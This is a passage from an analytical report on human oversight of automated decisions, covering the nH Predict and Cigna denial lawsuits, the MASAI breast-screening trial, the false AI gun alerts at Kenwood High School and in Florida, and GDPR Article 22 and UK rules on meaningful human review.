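The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Those two figures are weak evidence of how often the denials were wrong. Of 100,000 patients who lost coverage, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The error rate would be 0.18% if all the unappealed denials were correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. The patients who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases or the most persistent families, so the true rate is likely to be well below 90%, but nobody can calculate it from appeals. This is the selective labels problem again, with patients and their families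 choosing which cases get a second review.

Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) quoted more recent figures from two federal inspectors' reports in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. When patients appealed after the company refused to approve their admission to a nursing home, it reversed its decision 99.7% of the time. A rate this high suggests that the first reviews were poor or often lacked documents that arrived later. But these cases concerned admission, not length of stay. They also date from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews in May 2023.

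The senators also report that UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. According to UnitedHealth's filing, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. If that is correct, something other than the software explains the difference, such as stricter criteria or pressure to save money, and removing the software would leave much of the problem in place.

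An earlier investigation by the same subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing homes more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but Ross and Herman's sources say the new owner also hired many more clinical staff and standardised their training, so the increase can't be attributed to the forecasts alone.

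KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and their advocates also noticed coverage often ending on the day the software had predicted. Reviewers may have followed the forecast. Or coordinators may have used the forecast to decide when to review a patient, and coverage can end only after a review. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how often reviews near the predicted date led to a longer stay, especially for patients who were recovering more slowly than expected.

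### The Lokken case

The lawsuit began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and they want to represent everyone who lost benefits in this way.

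In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two rest on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court will have to decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether each patient needed more care. A doctor's signature on a refusal is therefore unlikely to settle the case if the plaintiffs can show that the forecast determined the result.

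The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, concerns the evidence that UnitedHealth must hand over. The company has to produce:

- its policies and training material for nursing home claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict
- documents about how the software works, what it was for and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
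- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care
- documents from its internal AI review board and from government investigations of its use of AI in these claims
- documents about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth

The court refused to order the release of the source code, the underlying data, or the rules and medical guidelines the software is based on. It also refused requests for the company's general revenue and profit figures and for records on types of facility where naviHealth doesn't use the tool.

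The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth had objected to one request, saying it rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes them, and the court replied that the parties could argue the point later. The order also did not find that any denial was wrong.

Without the code and data, the plaintiffs will find it hard to test whether the forecasts were accurate. But their case depends more on how people used the forecasts, and the staff records are better evidence of that. If the records are complete, the plaintiffs can check whether coordinators asked for fewer extensions after the target fell from 3% to 1%, and whether those who missed it were punished. They can also compare practice before and after July 2019, when naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth.

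Later rulings have not settled the main question either. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, calls the central allegation false and notes that no witness had yet given a deposition. It responds to the plaintiffs' new damages argument that misleading bids had led the government to approve payment rates that were too high. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that such lawsuits cannot challenge rates a regulator has approved. The magistrate judge allowed this on 1 September without ruling on whether the defence is valid, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

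Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no decision on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Under a May 2026 scheduling order, the case was due to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but the court has since changed some of the earlier deadlines.

### Denials signed in batches

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a different kind of review. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that the plaintiffs allege a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case.

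At one a second, a doctor could sign 3,600 denials in an hour. Reviewing that many for five minutes each would take 300 hours. If the allegation is true, the doctors cannot have read the individual claims and were only signing decisions the software had made.

Signing a batch can be reasonable. If a simple rule rejects claims for a test that a plan never covers, a doctor may learn more by examining the rule and a random sample of its results than by opening every claim. But the sample has to be large enough. If the doctor checks 100 denials and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by Lonkar's formula. In a batch of 3,600, that would be 108 people wrongly refused payment.

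The two lawsuits describe different ways for a review to fail, and an insurer would need different records to detect them. A log of the time spent on each decision would reveal a doctor who signs one denial a second, but not the problem that naviHealth's former employees describe, because a coordinator can study a patient's chart for an hour, conclude that the patient needs another week, and still not ask for it. To find such cases, the insurer could have coordinators record, before they see the forecast, how many days they think a patient needs, and then compare that number with the days they request.

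## Breast screening: a randomised trial of sending fewer scans to a second reader

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If both find it suspicious, or if they disagree, radiologists usually discuss the case before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. The second reading takes a lot of work and finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

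Lång and colleagues ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden to test whether software could choose the scans that need a second reader.

### Who read which scans

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The designers expected about a tenth of scans to score 10, but only 7.2% did. Software failures left another 0.7% without a score, and these got standard double reading.

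Radiologists could see the score before they opened a scan. If the score was 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had read the scan. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall the women with flagged scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists made every recall decision, and two of them decided difficult cases together at a consensus meeting. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the special flag, so they were clearly willing to disagree with the software.

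### More cancers found with 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The readings per 1,000 women are calculated from the trial's counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
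|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per 1,000 women | 1,155 | 2,075 |

The AI group needed 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women, a 44% cut that matches the interim report on the first 80,000 women. The trial did not measure reading times, but at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save radiologists about 18 hours per 1,000 women.

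False alarms hardly changed. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and 76 of those extra recalls were women with cancer.

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and did. This shows that the AI-supported procedure is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but does not show that it is better.

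The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial counted interval cancers as those screening had missed. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Radiologists therefore found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

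Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were invasive but small. If the AI group has fewer advanced cancers at its next screening, that will be good evidence that finding the extra cancers earlier helped.

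All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, so a programme with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

### What the choice of scans contributed

The interim report shows how unevenly cancers were spread across the scores:

| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
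|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reader can add only the cancers that the first one missed. Suppose the first reader catches four out of five visible cancers among scans that score 1 to 7. A perfect second reader would find about one more cancer for every 20,000 of these scans. Dropping most second readings would therefore miss few cancers, which is why a simple rule based on the highest scores works well here.

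But the reading rule can't easily explain why radiologists found more cancers. With fewer readings, they should have found slightly fewer, unless the lighter workload made them more careful. The marks, the visible scores and the special flag are more likely causes. Only the AI group had these, and it had them all together with the new reading rule, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

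A German study suggests that help with detection can have a large effect by itself. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that kept two readers for every scan. The software tagged unsuspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist passed a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert so that the radiologist would look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers in the AI group. After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI than without it. However, the study wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software.

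de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, separated the two effects more directly, using scans of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. First they looked at detection. After ordinary double reading, radiologists re-examined 1,345 scans that the software considered suspicious but the readers had passed. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from double reading. Four of those 11 women had already had their scans discussed by radiologists who decided against a recall.

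The researchers then simulated a rule that drops the second reader when the first reader and the software both classify a scan as normal. At one setting, this would have cut the workload by 37% without missing any cancer that double reading had found. The workload saving in Aberdeen therefore came from choosing which scans get a second reader, while the extra check found the additional cancers. The simulated result depends on radiologists reading just as well under the new rule, which de Vries and colleagues acknowledge they could not test.

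A future trial could settle the question by adding a third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's scores and marks. Comparing this group with standard double reading would show the effect of the scores and marks, and comparing it with the MASAI procedure would show the effect of dropping second readings.

### Scans that nobody reads

Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial does not show what would happen without one. Based on the interim figures, leaving scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved another 762 readings per 1,000 women and missed six of the 244 cancers. However, about a quarter of the recalls among women whose scans scored below 10 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves scans unread would need another way to follow up those women.

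The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach with women aged 50 to 69. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* describes the plan, in which radiologists read only scans with a Transpara score above 7. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that they read about a third of the scans. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. The 15% is a net increase, so the strategy could have missed some cancers in the unread scans but found a larger number of extra cancers in the rest.

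In another study, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with such scans and found 20 cancers. Leaving the scans unread would have missed those 20, or 1.2% of the group's cancers, and spared 1,885 women a false alarm. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading.

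*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied software to past scans from Norway. The 70% of scans it scored lowest included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found (1.8%). Both radiologists had given 12 of these a suspicion score above 2 out of 5, so some were not subtle. The same 70% included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Radiologists had passed those scans too, so leaving them unread would not have added to the misses, but the software would not have prevented those misses either.

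A programme could instead let the software decide when it is confident and have radiologists read the uncertain scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which this hybrid strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain scans, which are the ones this strategy leaves to them.

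Screening programmes are better placed than banks to count what they missed in unreviewed cases, because a cancer registry eventually records most diagnoses, whether or not a radiologist read the scan. But the count takes years, and a fault in the software could affect many women in the meantime.

### Whether a low score makes radiologists less careful

Keeping one human reader protects women only if that person still examines the scan carefully. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks on a scan, quickly signs it off as normal and misses a small tumour. With single reading, no second reader can catch the mistake.

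MASAI's designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists to some extent. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to dismiss fewer cancers when it was high. But a radiologist who expects to find nothing may also search less thoroughly.

The German study has some signs of this. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. That alone proves little, because normal scans are easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. The results for scans tagged as normal are more worrying:

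| Scans that the software tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. But radiologists could see the tag before they chose which software to use, and they may have switched to the ordinary viewer for scans that looked odd. The numbers are also small. And the rates of sending scans to consensus meetings and recalling women were both slightly higher, whereas skimming should have lowered them.

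Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a more direct test, an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists changed how they searched a scan only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and they handled false marks well. According to the article, the risk of a missed cancer may be highest in scans without marks, because radiologists may search them less.

Some evidence also suggests that radiologists don't simply defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%). The scans included an unusually high share of cancers, which probably kept readers alert. By contrast, a radiologist working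 through MASAI's low scores would see about one detectable cancer in 5,000 scans.

Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false alarm rate that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. The unchanged rate is reasonable evidence that radiologists did not trust the marks too much, but it provides little evidence about whether they trusted low scores too much. A radiologist who skims low-score scans would raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers.

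The later count of interval cancers is a better test, and it did not go up. But radiologists could have missed more cancers in low-score scans without raising the total if the marks prevented enough misses in high-score scans. Researchers could check this by running the software on the control group's scans and comparing interval cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7 in both groups. This should be possible because Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for later analysis.

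A screening programme could also hide the score until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, much as MASAI did with the marks. It would then have to put all the scans in one worklist. MASAI had separate lists for single and double reading, so a radiologist who opened the single-reading list would have known, even without seeing the scores, that no scan in it had scored 10.

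## A school gun alert: cancelled by reviewers, acted on anyway

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. Reviewers have that kind of control only if no one can act without their approval. On 20 October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled a false gun alert at Kenwood High School within two minutes. Armed police came anyway, because the principal had received the same alert and reported it.

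### From the alert to the handcuffs

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns, in 2023. Its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. When an object looks like a firearm, the software raises an alert, and trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety review it immediately. They notify the police if they validate the alert, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

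Omnilert's own monitoring team checks images before the district does. In this case it took the object for a gun and forwarded the image within seconds, as The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. The district gives this timeline for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
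| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

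Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty bag. Three other students allege that officers handcuffed and searched them too.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Banner's account of the office's report, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

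The police department also had the correct information. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the department, and ten of the 15 people notified were police staff, so some people in the department could have known the alert was false 17 minutes before the first officer reached the school. But the precinct received the call as a report of an armed person, and apparently nobody there connected it with the cancelled alert. The police later said officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That may well be true, but the information was 11 minutes out of date when the principal passed it on.

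### How a copy for information became a second route

The procedure made the safety office's review an approval gate, because the office called the police only after validating an alert. But any other recipient who believed an alert could call the police without that approval. The principal looked at the image and made a judgement, as the safety staff had, although the procedure gave principals no decision to make.

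Telling a principal early makes sense because someone has to lock the doors if the gun is real, and the principal may know that a student is carrying a prop for the school play. The principal is also a second route to the police, which provides some protection if the safety office wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun.

But each extra recipient is another person who can act on a false alert. Suppose a district's reviewers cancel 2,000 alerts, each of which also went to 12 other people. If each of those people mistakenly acts on one in 10,000 cancelled alerts, the district should expect 2.4 needless police responses, with about a 91% chance of at least one. Training that halves the rate of mistakes would cut the expected number to 1.2. Sending the alerts to two extra people instead of 12 would cut it to 0.4.

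These error rates are invented, but the volume is realistic. Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team, much as Kaiser Permanente hides its hospital alerts from ward staff. "Principals are not security experts," Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety in Charles County, told The Banner. In most cases, his team can draw on a principal's local knowledge by sending a picture and asking who the student is.

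Stoddard said Charles County had no false positives. That probably depends on what he counts as one, because he also described contacting the parents of students who had been playing with toy weapons. Baltimore County has many more students, so the two districts' records alone don't show that sending alerts to fewer people is safer.

### Whether the system worked as designed

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but also said the system had responded as designed. This defence is fair for the first two minutes, because the software is supposed to flag possible guns for people to check, and the district's reviewers checked this one quickly and correctly.

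Critics judged the whole chain of events by how it ended. County councilman Izzy Patoka said, "Clearly there is a failure here," as quoted by ArcaMax. His colleague Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that really bad outcomes have "multiple failure points". In *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, Branch (2025) objected more broadly that schools shouldn't be trying out unproven surveillance tools at all.

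The district's explanations support the critics. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, but later that week said that administrators were expected to deal directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson could get the rule wrong, a principal looking at a possible gun on a phone might not have known it either. And if the system did work as designed, the design allowed a message sent for information to lead to armed officers coming to a school.

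Allen's family suspected racial bias, because he is Black. The inspector general found none, noting that the software responds to objects and does not use race. That doesn't rule out bias, because the care-management score described earlier didn't use race either and still disadvantaged Black patients. A better test would compare how often false alerts involve Black and White students, and how often staff act on those alerts for each group. The second comparison matters because Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of White students.

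### Retraining and a lawsuit

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see an alert in the same format. The inspector general also recommended training school executives and the police twice a year. The district had told investigators that it trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this.

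The district promised to adopt the recommendations. It said in a statement quoted in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025, and that the police had reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedures. Administrators worried about an alert are now supposed to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

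Most of these changes depend on people remembering a rule. They should make mistakes rarer, but a principal who receives an alert can still send it to the police. Cutting the number of recipients would prevent more mistakes, although the recommendation was only to review that number.

Another false alarm followed in November, when an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same district. They searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025). The Kansas City Defender reported that the city council in neighbouring Baltimore held a hearing in January 2026 on how well Omnilert and a rival system, Evolv, work.

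On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, they allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. No court has tested these allegations yet.

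Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations that the software rated the bag a gun with 90% confidence and that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the footage. The complaint also describes more than 99% of the district's alerts as false positives. That is a stronger claim than the finding that fewer than 1% needed the police, because an alert about a realistic toy gun, for example, may be correct and still not need a police response.

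The students also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). This seems overstated, since the district had a review procedure and its reviewers caught the error. The complaint is stronger on what happened after the cancellation.

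*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms. Omnilert has apologised for the students' fear and said it is reviewing the lawsuit. It could argue that the district had cancelled the alert long before the police arrived, but the students can reply that Omnilert's own reviewers had approved the image as showing a gun.

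### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), drawing on the police report, says a system called ZeroEyes had flagged a student in camouflage who was holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) says human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police. The school went into lockdown.

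An officer searched classrooms without finding the suspect. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the flagged image, the rifle might be a band instrument. This account is from The Washington Post, as excerpted by Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*.

In Florida the review controlled the action, since reviewers approved the alert and the police came, but the reviewers were wrong. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers were right, but their decision didn't control what happened. (Omnilert's team had made the same kind of mistake as the Florida reviewers, and it would have done no harm if the district's cancellation had been final.)

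ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said that sending officers was better than not responding, according to Particle.news' *AI Alert Triggers Florida School Lockdown After Clarinet Is Mistaken*. This is reasonable if an image is truly ambiguous, because missing a gunman would be far worse than an unnecessary lockdown. But sending armed officers after a child also carries a risk of death. The dispatchers made their correction by looking more closely at the image the police already had, so a more careful first review might have avoided the alarm.

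Reviewers can also keep checking an alert while officers are on their way, if a correction can still reach those officers. In Florida, the correction reached officers after the search had begun. At Kenwood, it was ready before anyone called the police but didn't reach the officers in time.

The two failures need different fixes. Longer video clips, or a second reviewer who didn't know the first one's decision, might have prevented the Florida lockdown. At Kenwood the district's reviewers had already reached the right answer, so making them more accurate would not have changed the outcome.

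They also need different tests. A district can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting images of clarinets and umbrellas among the alerts, but a district that did only this would have counted Kenwood as a success. To find out whether people act on cancelled alerts, it could run drills in which it issues a test alert, cancels it and sees whether anyone tries to call the police. It could also compare its list of cancelled alerts with the police dispatch log.

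### One route, a cancellation that reaches everyone, and a default

For review to work as a gate, an alert must reach the police only through the reviewers. A principal who sees a gun in the corridor should call the police immediately. But a principal who has seen only the alert's image has no better evidence than the reviewers, and should call the reviewers instead. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. This could delay the response to a real attack, so someone must always answer the reviewers' phone. The Kenwood principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff, and a rule that sends everyone to the safety office works only if the office responds.

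A cancellation has to reach everyone who saw the alert, including people who received it second-hand. A follow-up text goes only to the original recipients, and a screenshot doesn't show whether the alert is still active. If the link in the alert had opened a page with its current status, a principal who followed it at 7:17 would have seen "cancelled" above the image.

The last chance to stop a mistaken response is at dispatch. The Lawyers' Committee wants the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These steps could have stopped the response at Kenwood even though the principal missed the text, but only if the caller had mentioned the alert. A dispatcher who is told only about a suspicious person with a weapon has no reason to look for a cancellation.

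Finally, everyone needs to know what to do while the review is pending. The district's published procedure covers alerts that reviewers validate or cancel, but not alerts they haven't answered yet. Waiting for an answer could be disastrous if the gun is real, and letting each recipient decide recreates the problem at Kenwood. A sensible default would let school staff take precautions that are easy to undo, such as locking the doors, while only the reviewers may call the police about the image. If the reviewers haven't answered within, say, two minutes, the alert could go to a police dispatcher who can see the image and decide. The alert should include this rule, since a principal who has just received a picture of a possible gun won't stop to look up the procedure.

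## When the law counts a human sign-off as a decision

At Kenwood High School, the reviewers made the right decision, but the police came anyway. Consumer lending has nearly the opposite problem, because a lender can formally make a decision that another company's score has already determined. European law can treat that score as the decision, even if the lender's staff sign off on the outcome.

### A credit score that was already a decision

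SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

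This defence mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender alone had made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

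The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. It considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply. First, there has to be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the decision has to be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low. Because lenders relied on the score so strongly, the score itself had a significant effect.

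The judges also wanted to close a gap in applicants' rights. Anyone subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could not demand this information from SCHUFA, which has it, and the lender usually could not provide it.

Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about refusals. The same score may therefore be a decision at a lender that follows it almost automatically but only advice at one that gives it little weight. The judgment sets no percentage for "almost all". According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether an exception applied.

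The judges did not explain what a bank employee would have to do for the decision to count as human, but Europe's data protection authorities give more specific guidance. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk signs every refusal that a low score triggers, Article 22 still applies because the score determines the outcome.

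Having people review decisions after they take effect does not help either. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily shut out drivers suspected of fraud, and drivers with low ratings could lose access temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority found that nobody had intervened in these decisions.

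Uber has appealed. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. But even a short suspension costs a driver income. A bank that freezes accounts automatically and has an analyst check them the next morning could also face the argument that even a short freeze does harm.

### What the rules require of a reviewer

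The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 in UK law and defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, along with matching ones for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

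The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records, but organisations can make most other significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. According to the government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, challenge the decision and have a person intervene.

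The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes what meaningful human involvement requires. The reviewer needs the training to understand the system's logic and limits, the authority to change the outcome, and enough time to do so before the decision takes effect. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision. This all applies to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in each one.

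Spot checks therefore don't make a whole process human. Suppose a bank automatically approves 7,000 of 10,000 loan applications, automatically declines 1,000 and sends the other 2,000 to analysts. If analysts also check a random 5% of the automatic refusals before the letters go out, they cover 50 applicants. The other 950 refusals are still solely automated. The bank may be allowed to send them, but those applicants are entitled to the safeguards. The same applies to cases nobody opens during a veto window.

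The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which happens when somebody asks for a review after an automated decision. A careful review at that stage may correct the result, but the original decision was still automated.

The guidance may still change. The ICO consulted on it in 2026 and plans to use it for a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

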